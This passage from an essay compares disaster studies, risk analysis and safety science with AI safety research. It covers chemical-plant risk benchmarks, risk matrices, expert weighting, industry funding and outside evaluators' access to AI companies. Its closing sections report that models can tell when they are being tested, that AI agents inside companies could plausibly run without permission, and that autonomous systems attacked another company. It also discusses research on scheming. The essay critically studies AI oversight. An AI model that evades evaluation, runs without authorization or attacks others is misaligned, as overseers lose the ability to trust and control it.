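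Stehrenberger thinks the early definition lasted because it suited the people who used it. The military sponsors wanted research on events that, like a nuclear attack, came suddenly and hit a particular place. Quick-response teams needed the same kind of event, since they could not time their arrival for the start of a drought. Slow disasters, including most epidemics, therefore got less attention. Quarantelli's own history, *Disaster Studies* (1987), likewise traces the field's lasting choices of subject and method to the narrow practical questions it began with.

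Researchers were still arguing over how to define a disaster in 2005, when Perry and Quarantelli edited a second book of essays called *What Is a Disaster?* Its contributors included a conservation architect from New Delhi and the head of an English management school. Some researchers worried that a field was unhealthy if it couldn't define its subject. Others replied that anthropologists had once counted 164 definitions of culture and kept working. They were probably right that a field can survive without an agreed definition. Risk analysis and safety science didn't settle their definitions either, and universities in Stavanger and China taught them anyway.

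### Degrees for emergency managers

Most students who take a degree in this area today study emergency management rather than studying with researchers like Quarantelli. Emergency management programs train people to plan for disasters and run the response, usually for a city, county or state. The University of North Texas started the first American bachelor's program in 1983. By 1994 there were only four, all based on teaching material from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), according to the trade magazine Government Technology.

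FEMA, which had absorbed the old civil defense office, ran a training institute that taught about 5,000 responders a year and turned away another 5,000. John McKay, the institute's director, suggested that colleges could teach some of these responders if FEMA persuaded more colleges to start degree programs, as North Texas had. His suggestion led to FEMA's Higher Education Program, which supplies course material, keeps a list of degree programs and holds a yearly meeting for the people who teach them. Four years later, the Society for Risk Analysis asked Washington for university centers and got only polite letters. FEMA had supported degree programs because it needed the graduates, or at least knew people who did.

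The program worked if the aim was to get more colleges to teach the subject. FEMA's database listed 277 institutions in 2023, and about 87,700 people had graduated by then, according to *State of the Community 5-Year Trend Report* (Bennett Gayle and Dadson, 2024). Most of the programs that answered the report's survey were no more than 15 years old, and bachelor's degrees were the most common kind in four of the five years covered. Over 40 percent of students were older, already employed, or returning to education after working in the industry, and about a quarter had military connections. Only around 40 percent of institutions answer the survey in a typical year, so all these figures are rough.

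Many of the teachers in these programs have little job security, since part-time staff outnumber every other category by about three to one. More than half of the part-time staff have worked in emergency management, compared with between a quarter and a third of tenured and tenure-track professors. That experience is valuable in teaching, but people who are paid by the class have little time for research. Doctorates are the rarest degree the programs offer, so the field trains few of its own future professors. Programs also report that research money is hard to get, both inside and outside their universities.

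This makes it hard to call emergency management a discipline in the sense used here, although it has far more degree programs than risk analysis. Bennett Gayle and Dadson call it a profession. Programs mostly judge their success by enrollment, numbers of graduates and whether students find jobs, and none of their six most common measures is about research. Jacksonville State University's *Academic Programs* describes an "interdisciplinary curriculum" for its bachelor's degree in emergency management, and the university also offers a master's and a doctorate in the subject.

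Disaster studies therefore has two poorly connected parts. The researchers have the journals and the doctorates, often in sociology or geography, while the emergency management programs have most of the students. Delaware's degrees in disaster science combine elements of both. In principle, the students could pay for permanent posts in disaster research, as undergraduates did in communications, but the reliance on part-time teachers suggests that most colleges teach them more cheaply instead.

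Growth is no longer certain either. In 2023, 32 percent of the programs reported that enrollment had fallen over the previous three years, up from 13 percent in 2019, though about 65 percent expected it to rise. Many programs also depend on FEMA for teaching material and contacts, and in January 2025 President Trump talked of getting rid of the agency. Without FEMA, the colleges could keep teaching but would lose the shared list and yearly meeting that have helped them act as one field.

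## Did academic status make the risk sciences more rigorous?

Regulators often require quantitative risk assessments. Researchers have tested how reliable these are by having several teams assess the same chemical plant and comparing their results.

### How analysts build a risk assessment

Analysts studying a plant that stores ammonia, a toxic gas used to make fertilizer, first decide what their study covers, such as whether it includes the trucks and ships that deliver the ammonia. Then they list the accidents that could happen. Some go through the equipment piece by piece, asking what would follow if a valve stuck or the pressure rose. Others start from a release of gas and work backward to its causes, or use checklists based on past accidents.

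The analysts next estimate how often each accident would happen. Suppose the plant has 500 meters of pipe, and records from other plants suggest one break a year for every 10 million meters. The analysts would expect a break about once in 20,000 years. If ammonia flows through the pipe for only 20 hours a year, they might divide the rate by 438, which gives one break in nearly 9 million years.

Some accidents happen only when several things go wrong together, and analysts draw these combinations as a "fault tree". If a tank bursts only when a valve sticks (a 1 in 100 chance) and an alarm also fails (1 in 1,000), the chance of a burst is 1 in 100,000, provided the two failures are independent. A power cut that disabled both would make a burst far more likely.

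The analysts then work out how fast the ammonia escapes, how far the cloud drifts in different weather, and what concentration kills people. They combine all this to get two main results. Individual risk is the yearly chance of death for someone who stays at a particular spot around the clock. Societal risk is how often an accident would kill at least 10 people, or 100, or 1,000.

*Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) lists eight processes in a typical risk assessment, from choosing competent people to reporting the limits of the results. Analysts have to get all eight right, and they seldom learn from experience whether they did. Suppose an assessment predicts that a plant will have one serious accident in a million years, when the true rate is one in a thousand. The plant still has a 96 percent chance of running for forty years without one, so its owners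 will probably never discover the mistake.

### Eleven teams, then seven

Between 1988 and 1990, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, coordinated an exercise in which 11 teams assessed the same ammonia store. One participant, the consultancy Technica, planned to run its software on the plant twice, once quickly with the default settings and once with more manual work, according to a project record in CORDIS, the Commission's research database. The teams' final results differed enormously. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) explain in *ASSURANCE* that the reasons could not be traced in enough detail in that exercise.

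A second exercise, called ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 to find those reasons. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams assessed another ammonia store. The plant was real, but the organizers kept its identity secret and changed its surroundings. Every team received the same documents, could visit the site and saw the answers to the other teams' questions. The organizers and teams also agreed on some common assumptions, which should have made their results more similar.

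| What the teams estimated | Lowest answer | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between breaks in one 10-inch pipe | 2,500 years | 50 million years |
| Distance at which gas from a burst pressurized tank could start to kill people | 570 m | 3,800 m |
| Average distance from the plant at which a resident's yearly risk of death falls to 1 in 100,000 | 125 m | 1,310 m |
| Number of people harmed in an accident expected once in 100,000 years | 20 | 2,000 |

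The pipe shows how this happened. One team assumed it was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed constant use. The teams also counted different lengths of it, from 10 to 900 meters. Yet the team that counted only 10 meters predicted the most frequent breaks, because it thought damage from outside was the main danger. Some teams took different failure rates from the same database. None of these choices is absurd, but the differences between them multiply when they are combined in one estimate.

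Other differences came from gaps in the science. For a spill of refrigerated ammonia from a ship onto water, the teams' estimates of how far a lethal concentration would reach ranged from 65 meters to 10 kilometers. Researchers had not settled how much of the ammonia would dissolve and how much would evaporate.

The teams did all identify the most important hazards. The six that calculated frequencies largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely, even when their figures were thousands of times apart. The teams also agreed that the plant was too dangerous for its surroundings, but this was easy to conclude because the organizers had invented a far denser population near the plant than any European country would permit.

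A risk assessment may help decide which part of a plant to fix first, but it is a poor guide to where a town can build houses. Based on one team's figures, a planner would have kept homes 570 meters from the pressurized tank, and based on another's, nearly four kilometers.

Because the teams could choose their own methods, the exercise shows how much the results can depend on which competent team a plant owner hires, not how closely two users of one method would agree. But Lauridsen and colleagues note that analysts have often reached significantly different results even with the same computer code. They also mention an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which the teams' own margins of error were much narrower than the differences between teams, which means each team was too confident in its estimates.

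These tests are hard to credit to risk analysis as an academic discipline. A government research body organized the first exercise and coordinated ASSURANCE with a Danish national laboratory. Only one of the seven ASSURANCE teams came from a university. The others came from research institutes, a regulator and a consultancy.

### What remains of the method

Rae and colleagues reviewed the European exercises and found that differences of more than a thousandfold were common, with the largest about a millionfold. They then asked what a defender of quantitative risk assessment could still claim.

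The strongest claim for quantitative risk assessment is that its final number is accurate enough to decide whether a plant is safe. Rae and colleagues reject this because a method can't be accurate if competent users get wildly different answers. A more modest claim is that working through the calculation improves safety more than cheaper methods that don't use numbers. George Apostolakis, a prominent defender of the method, argued in 2004 that it helps engineers set priorities, combine knowledge from different fields and notice what they don't know. Rae and colleagues find this plausible but untested. The weakest claim is that the method does some good, which is probably true but a weak justification for such expensive assessments.

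They still want engineers to use the method, and they offer a "maturity model" for telling good assessments from bad ones. It sorts flaws into four levels:

- A Level One report is unrepeatable. It leaves out so much, such as its scope or data, that nobody can tell whether the work was sound.
- A Level Two report is invalid. Its errors swamp the answer, for instance because the analysts ignored human mistakes or software.
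- A Level Three report is valid but inaccurate, because its flaws distort the answer without dominating it.
- A Level Four report is accurate but open to challenge, because the science itself is unsettled.

A reviewer should deal with the lowest level first, since there is little point in debating the toxicology if the report doesn't identify the plant design. Rae and colleagues once saw an assessment that wrongly put the chance of a containment system failing at 1 in 10⁷². The analysts had assumed that twelve bolts would fail independently. Multiplying a one-in-a-million chance of failure for each bolt gives that figure, but one batch of bad steel could weaken all twelve.

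The three researchers checked their list against nine published peer reviews of risk assessments, on subjects from nuclear reactors to gluten in food. All but two of the flaws on the list came up in at least one review, and the researchers had seen those two in their own work. This is good evidence that the flaws are real, but weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the researchers added any new flaw they found in the reviews. They also chose the levels by their own judgment.

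The reviews also show how much peer reviewers can disagree. One reviewer of the gluten assessment found mainly Level One flaws, while another found mainly Level Four flaws. The Joint Research Centre studied such disagreement in a third exercise, described in *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007). This time, teams from national authorities each reviewed the same existing study of a Hungarian plant, as an inspector would, rather than assessing a plant from scratch. This let the organizers compare the teams' judgments.

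### The trouble with risk matrices

Many organizations use a risk matrix instead of calculating frequencies. The matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, usually colored from green to red. Someone puts each hazard in a box, and managers deal with those in the red boxes first.

Suppose a simple risk matrix scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and divides each scale into low and high at 0.5. A hazard that scores 0.49 on both scales is rated low on both. A second hazard scores 0.51 for likelihood and only 0.05 for severity, and it ranks higher because its likelihood is rated high. But the first hazard's expected loss (likelihood times severity) is 0.24, about nine times the second's 0.026. Managers who follow the matrix would therefore address the less serious hazard first.

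Tony Cox, who had argued for a doctorate in risk analysis at the Society's 1991 panel, made the general case against risk matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed that a typical matrix can reliably compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because many different hazards end up in the same box. Matrices can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. They do worst when likely hazards tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe, which is common in practice.

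If every hazard's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, every hazard in the low-low box of the matrix above has an expected loss above 0.125, and every hazard outside it has an expected loss below 0.125. Managers who used the matrix to rank a hazard in that box against one outside it would therefore always be wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right about half the time.

Defenders reply that matrices are only for rough sorting, that they prompt discussion, and that real ones have more boxes. With five bands on each scale, a matrix would no longer rank the first pair of hazards in the wrong order, since both would fall in the middle band for likelihood and the worse one would have the higher severity. But it would now rank a hazard scoring 0.39 and 0.19 below one scoring 0.41 and 0.01, though the first hazard's expected loss is 18 times larger. Duijm (2015), in *Recommendations on the Use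 and Design of Risk Matrices*, suggested replacing the boxes with a chart that has continuous scales. That solves the problem, but people would then have to estimate likelihood and severity as numbers, which they were using a matrix to avoid.

Cox's criticism of risk matrices appeared in *Risk Analysis*, the Society's own journal, and Duijm's in *Safety Science*. Journals can publish such criticism, but they have no power over the companies that use the matrices. When Duijm wrote, seven years after Cox, matrices were still a regular feature of risk management standards.

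### Testing the experts

When data are scarce, analysts ask experts and usually give their answers equal weight. This assumes that the experts are equally good at judging what they don't know.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, proposed in the 1980s that analysts should test experts before relying on their judgment. The analyst asks each expert ten or more questions from the expert's own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true answer 90 percent of the time. An expert whose ranges contain only three of ten true answers is badly overconfident. Experts also get credit for narrow ranges, since anyone can capture the true answer by giving a wide enough range. The analyst then gives the most weight to the experts with the best scores on the questions that matter.

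*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reviewed 49 studies with 516 experts, on subjects from volcanoes to air traffic control. Only 133 of the experts passed a standard statistical test of whether the ranges they gave fitted the true answers. Most panels included at least one or two who passed, so it was worth identifying them.

Cooke and colleagues set the weights using about 80 percent of the test questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. It won because its forecasts were more precise, although equal weighting fitted the true answers slightly better on average. A regulator who mainly fears an outcome outside the forecast range might reasonably prefer the wider range that equal weighting gives.

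They also checked whether the best experts had simply been lucky. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who differed only by chance. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95 percent of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas chance alone would be expected to produce that result in two or three.

This is an improvement in method, though its inventor helped to judge it. Academic status deserves some of the credit, but Cooke's post was in mathematics rather than safety science. He published an early version in 1987 through the mathematics department at Delft, which also had a safety science group. European and American nuclear safety projects took up the method in the 1990s. It has spread less widely than Cooke would like, and the 2019 paper attributes this to the time the method takes and a shortage of analysts with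 enough mathematics.

### Publishing a lot and testing little

Some safety science researchers say their field is stuck, even though it has more university posts and more accidents to count than risk analysis, which should make it the more rigorous of the two.

Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, complain that researchers publish a great deal about every safety theory but seldom test whether acting on one prevents harm. They write that "safety science is usually where research programs come to die", judging the field by a standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Under that standard, a healthy research program makes new predictions that other theories don't make, and some of them come true. In an unhealthy one, researchers keep adjusting the theory to explain what has already happened.

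Their clearest example is an unresolved contest between accident theories. STAMP, which the engineer Nancy Leveson introduced in 2004, treats accidents as failures of control. FRAM, associated with the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, focuses on how ordinary variations in people's work combine in unexpected ways. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose of a drug. Someone using STAMP might find that the pharmacy had no way to learn that a new label confused people, while someone using FRAM might find that a late delivery, a busy shift and an interrupted check, each normal, had coincided.

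Both explanations are sensible, and a hospital could learn from either. But neither predicts which wards will make the most mistakes next year, so no result could favor one over the other. Rae and colleagues write that the field has not yet found a case in which the two models make different, testable predictions. Researchers have instead published many case studies that apply one model or the other. Rae and colleagues also say that STAMP has barely changed since 2004.

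Safety cases have a similar history. These are written arguments that a system is safe, and regulators rely on them in industries such as aviation, rail and nuclear power. The first paper about them in *Safety Science* appeared in 1996, and twenty years later a review in the same journal was still calling for research on whether they work.

The manifesto proposes seven commitments for researchers, including studying everyday work more than accidents, watching it directly instead of relying on questionnaires, and describing what people do before telling them to change. It is an opinion piece based on examples its writers chose, but it cites systematic reviews that found few evaluations of safety measures, most of them poor. Its complaint also fits the history of "safety culture", an idea that spread after a 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster.

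Researchers still have no agreed definition of safety culture, as Sherratt, Szabo and Hallowell point out in *Seeking a scientific and pragmatic approach to safety culture*. Some treat it as a company's rules and procedures, some as attitudes that a survey can measure, and others as shared beliefs that take months of observation to understand. Two studies of "safety culture" may therefore have measured different things. Sherratt and colleagues want to drop the term and study the things it covers separately. Dropping it will be difficult because companies advertise their safety culture and some North American regulators now expect firms to prove they have a good one.

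### Is risk analysis a science anyway?

In *Is Risk Analysis Scientific?* (2014), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and the Stavanger professor Terje Aven concluded that risk analysis qualifies as a science, in both its applied and its generic work. They judged it by its subject matter, by whether it produces the best available knowledge on that subject, and by whether its researchers follow the norms of science. Decisions about which risks to accept depend partly on values, so scientists' inability to settle them does not make the field less scientific.

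Aven has also argued, with Bjørnar Heide, that a risk assessment can be valid without matching any true accident rate, because a probability may express only the analyst's uncertainty, given what the analyst knows. On that view, two teams with different knowledge can give different probabilities without either being wrong.

This argument reasonably supports the field's claim to be a science. It doesn't excuse the disagreement between the ammonia assessments, because the teams had the same documents and a planner still needs to know where to put the houses. Hansson and Aven's standard of "best available knowledge" is also fairly easy to meet when nobody else is trying to answer the question.

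Risk analysis and safety science have produced good criticism from Cooke, Aven and Rae, who held university posts and published their arguments in journals. But academic posts and journals did not reliably get rid of bad methods. In 2014, Rae and colleagues saw no sign that empirical studies had changed how practitioners carried out risk assessments. Disaster researchers, by contrast, used fieldwork to overturn the belief in mass panic long before they had their own journal.

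### Testing the tests of AI

AI safety researchers rely heavily on evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous or tends to behave badly. Evaluations raise the same two questions as the ammonia assessments: whether the test measures the ability or behavior it is named after, and whether another team would get the same answer.

Peer review has not been enough to ensure clear definitions or sound statistics in AI evaluation. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 language model benchmarks from peer-reviewed papers at leading conferences. Many tested qualities such as "reasoning" or "safety" without a clear, agreed definition, much as safety researchers do with "culture". Only about 16 percent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the difference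 between scores of 71 and 69 percent is due to chance.

Some errors are in the scoring. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines tests in which an AI system carries out a task instead of just answering a question. One popular test simulates an airline's customer service and includes some impossible requests, for which the correct response is to leave the booking records alone. A program that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks. A safety test could easily go wrong in the same way. If it counts every harmless outcome as good behavior, a model too incompetent to cause harm will look well behaved.

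An AI model, unlike a chemical plant, may be able to detect when it is being assessed. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of test transcripts and records of ordinary use. The best models could tell them apart far better than chance, though not as well as people could. Good behavior in a test is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere, although this doesn't prove that models behave better during tests.

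Alignment research has faced a critique similar to the manifesto. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, compared studies of AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers were too ready to see human traits in their animals, and they relied on striking anecdotes. The paper found similar habits in research on scheming, along with missing control conditions and a lack of clear theory. It did not conclude that scheming is impossible. A dangerous behavior may be worth reporting even if it has happened only once, but a single transcript can't show how often a model behaves that way.

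AI researchers have one large advantage over people who study refineries. They can run the same test on the same model thousands of times, then change one detail and run it again. This lets them easily measure how much a result depends on the wording of a question or the software around the model. They lose this advantage if a company withdraws the model or won't let outsiders test it.

A good journal would help with some of this. Careful reviewers can insist on error bars, clear definitions and control conditions, and the Alignment Journal pays for careful reviews. But its organizers did not at first plan to publish replications of experiments, so a team that repeated a published safety test and got a different result might have to submit its work elsewhere.

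Someone arranged for seven capable teams to assess the same ammonia plant. Each team produced a detailed report, but the reports disagreed. That disagreement was the main problem with the assessments, and no reviewer could have discovered it by reading only one of them. A journal can publish the same kind of comparison for AI models, but somebody else has to pay several teams to do the same work, and a developer has to give them access.

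## Did academic status make researchers independent of those who paid them?

People who study danger can depend on others in three ways. Funders choose which questions to pay for. Companies and governments control the data, sites and machines that researchers need to examine. Some contracts also let a sponsor delay, edit or block a report before anyone else reads it.

Suppose a professor wants to know whether a solvent harms factory workers. The manufacturer can offer to pay for a study of some other chemical, refuse to share its workers' medical records, or share them on condition that it approves the paper. Any of these could keep the public from ever learning whether the solvent is harmful, even though the professor's job is safe.

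### Chemical companies and the Society for Risk Analysis

Industry was funding risk analysis before the field had a professional society. In 1975 chemical companies founded an institute to study the toxicology of common chemicals. Unlike drugs and pesticides, most of these chemicals did not legally have to be tested. Deisler and Schwing credit the institute with a large influence on the methods of toxicology and risk assessment. Its postdoctoral program also trained scientists who later worked in the field. The research was useful, but by funding it, the companies that made the chemicals helped decide which chemicals risk analysts studied and who entered the field.

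Companies also organized to influence how the government used such research. In 1977 the federal workplace safety agency proposed a policy on substances that cause cancer. Manufacturers fought it and founded the American Industrial Health Council, which dealt with federal agencies on risk science until 2000. Deisler and Schwing write that companies opposed the policy because it was unscientific, but Deisler had worked at Shell for about 33 years, and a union official might have said that companies opposed it because of its cost.

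The Society itself took corporate money, though apparently not a great deal. It was nearly broke in 1984, with $187 left after expenses from an income of $61,870. Lester Lave, who became president the next year, tried to recruit more "sustaining members", organizations that made gifts to the Society. Their number rose from nine in 1985 to 22 in 1988, then fell to five by 2000. Chemical and oil companies were the largest group, and tobacco and food companies, trade associations and consultancies also gave. According to Deisler and Schwing, the gifts came without conditions and paid for things like student prizes and travel and visiting speakers. It is hard to see how a company could buy a finding that way. Chevron's two-year fellowship likewise supported a person rather than a particular result.

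By 2000 the Society had steadier income. Dues brought in more than a third of its revenue, and a new publishing contract was expected to add $160,000 that year. Here the structures of a discipline did increase independence, because a society funded by dues and journal sales can risk displeasing a donor. AI safety's new institutions are not yet in that position. IASEAI relies heavily on philanthropic grants, and the Alignment Journal has to find money to pay its reviewers for every paper.

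### John Graham and the Harvard center

In 2001 President George W. Bush nominated John Graham to run the White House office that reviews major federal regulations. Graham was a former president of the Society and had founded the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. About 60 percent of the center's $3 million annual budget came from private grants, most of them from corporations, according to newspaper figures repeated in Fox News' *Activists Attack Bush Regulatory Czar Nominee*. The donors included General Motors, Exxon and Monsanto.

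The consumer group Public Citizen said the appointment would give industry "a back door to the White House" and help it dismantle protections in the name of "sound science". Many public health campaigners were already suspicious of that phrase. In 1993 a public relations firm working for the tobacco company Philip Morris had set up The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, while the company was fighting the EPA's finding that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer.

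One of the critics' examples was a study of drivers who use mobile phones. Center for Effective Government's *Concerns About John Graham* (2002) pointed out that Graham had received funding from AT&T Wireless before the study came out in July 2000. According to the study's summary, quoted in the Congressional Record's *Nomination of John D. Graham of Massachusetts* (2001), phoning while driving endangers drivers and other people, but "it may be premature to enact substantial restrictions". The summary recommended public education in the meantime. A phone company would have liked that conclusion, but the evidence was thin in 2000, and a cautious researcher with no phone company funding might have reached it too.

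Thompson (2001), chairman of the U.S. Senate committee, defended Graham in *Opening Statement*, saying that the center had often reached conclusions against its donors' interests and that all of Graham's studies had been peer reviewed. He answered the charge that Graham was under the influence of tobacco companies by noting that Graham had often called smoking a great public health risk. Another statement to the committee said that the center also received considerable public money and had stricter conflict-of-interest rules than Harvard itself.

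Findings that donors dislike are good evidence of independence, although smoking was the only example in Thompson's short statement. Peer review is weaker evidence. Reviewers can check a study's reasoning, but they cannot see the studies that nobody proposed because no sponsor would have paid for them.

Senator Joseph Lieberman opposed Graham for a different reason, and did not accuse him of corruption. Lieberman told the Senate that Graham's kind of cost-benefit analysis might favor spending on bicycle helmets over cutting pollution from oil refineries, and that helmets would do nothing for a family living next to a refinery. Graham thought society should spend its limited resources where they save the most lives. Companies that want fewer pollution rules have a reason to fund someone who already thinks this way, and they don't need to ask him to change his results. Disclosing the donation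 doesn't solve this problem, because even if every finding is honest, the public will still hear more from researchers whose questions suit industry.

Graham's record did not always suit his donors. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote to Lieberman that Graham had been a major advocate of stronger car safety measures. Graham had also warned that fuel economy standards might lead to smaller, more dangerous cars, an argument that carmakers liked.

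Some Democrats supported Graham, including Carl Levin, who issued a joint statement with Thompson in favor of the nomination (Thompson and Levin 2001). The Senate confirmed him by 61 votes to 37, according to NRDC's *Senate Confirms Enemy of Regulations for Top Regulatory Post* (2001). Comparing the center's corporate-funded studies with its government-funded ones would have tested the charge better than either side's list of examples. Graham's professorship gave him some personal security, but the center still had to raise most of its budget from outside.

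### The Army expected panic

The Chicago field team found that panic was rare, contrary to what its military sponsors expected. Most people who had been through a disaster had acted sensibly, and many had started helping others before any official arrived. The finding also reached academic readers through an analysis of panic that Quarantelli, who had been on the team, published in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1954.

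Academic status explains little of this, since a graduate student led the team and the survey organization that ran it depended on outside contracts. It probably mattered more that the Army wanted to use the answer, because a general who plans for a panic that never comes will put soldiers in the wrong places. The Army also had no product to defend, and it had much less reason to suppress a study of tornado victims than a study of itself.

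University research wasn't always published either. The Johns Hopkins fieldwork on atomic weapons and troops stayed classified for years. Whether research was published depended on its subject and the terms of the contract.

Military money shaped the work. Researchers focused on sudden disasters and the hours after them, and they ran laboratory simulations that the Air Force paid for. But within that subject they had a lot of freedom. The sponsors had practical questions about civil defense, and the sociologists used the same field trips to study how organizations work under stress.

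Researchers also kept studying the subjects their sponsors had favored after the sponsors left. A funder's priorities can persist in a discipline for years because its members teach them to students as normal research.

### Asking employers for permission

Safety researchers need access to workplaces, and employers decide who gets it. The organizers of the second ammonia exercise kept the plant's identity secret, so other researchers couldn't go there to check what the teams had written.

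Sidney Dekker and the anthropologist James Nyce have argued that safety science neglects power. Researchers' reliance on employers may be one reason. Suppose a railway asks researchers why its track workers keep ignoring a safety rule. They can easily recommend clearer instructions or better training. But if the workers ignore the rule because a senior manager punishes delays, saying so means criticizing someone who can end the study and perhaps refuse the next one.

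Better methods can make researchers more dependent on employers. The manifesto for reality-based safety science rightly recommends direct observation over questionnaires, but a researcher needs the employer's consent to stand beside a machine for three months, while a union can hand out a questionnaire without it.

University posts have helped more with the choice of questions. Stavanger's safety programs began with oil company support, but paid research time later let Aven and his colleagues work on the general theory of risk without asking an oil company to fund it.

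### AI companies control what researchers need

AI safety researchers depend on outsiders in all three ways, often on the same company. Frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models) employ many of the researchers and own the models and computers they need. Some leading academics, including people on the Alignment Journal's boards, also work for these companies. A professor with a second job at a developer may see models that colleagues cannot, but university tenure does not protect the company job.

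Philanthropic money reduces this dependence but makes researchers depend on donors. A donor who worries about human extinction will fund different research from one who worries about biased hiring software. As with Graham, either donor can shape the field without influencing anyone's results.

Access to a company's systems is harder to replace than its money. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argued that testing a finished model shortly before its release is not enough. Its example was an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so outsiders who tested only the final model could not have caught it. Evaluators need to see training, internal use and the company's own safeguards, which they can do only if the company lets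 them in.

The nonprofit evaluator METR has been unusually frank about how this can affect its work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and a lot of confidential information. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start running without permission on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation very hard to stop.

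The companies could not veto the report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could drop out before approving the release of any of its confidential information, and readers would not have known that it had taken part. METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the project's design and how hard METR resisted redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

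METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good practice. But its relationship with the companies affected what it wrote, without the companies needing to censor anything. A university group that hoped to study next year's models would face the same temptation.

### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic began first, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. The second condition is difficult to meet, because the six METR employees on the team use Anthropic's workspace and equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to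 Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR also acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and tokens (the units companies use to measure and charge for model use).

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for Apollo and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, are detailed enough to compare with METR's terms at Anthropic.

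| Agreement | Access | What the company can keep out of a report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access, including internal tools | Anthropic can require certain redactions but has no veto over publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
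| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

All three agreements let the evaluator tell the public when redactions affected its conclusions. This right is valuable because it at least lets readers know when something important is missing.

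Anthropic gave broader access, but METR's first results show that broader access also gives a company more to remove. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and it may even be a good safety reason, but readers still have to take METR's word for conclusions whose best evidence they cannot see.

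METR published a conclusion that Anthropic might not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Transluce's terms are the most restrictive of the three. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether they get any extra access they ask for. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because the case for working inside a company is that some dangers appear before release. An unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's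 board, which can act on it and hear disputes from Transluce, but other researchers can't learn from that report.

Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), bar it from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI must also know about any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. Under these terms, an employee worried about safety might reasonably keep quiet.

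The other two agreements are very different from each other. METR will look for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding some of its actions. OpenAI picked the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, thinks this arrangement looks more like contract work than outside assessment.

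OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common rules for the four, including disclosure of conflicts of interest, and lets OpenAI request delays before publication. A short delay gives the company time to fix a dangerous flaw before attackers read about it, but it can also postpone publication of an awkward finding until after a product launch.

Several researchers told NPR that OpenAI had offered much less than it promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

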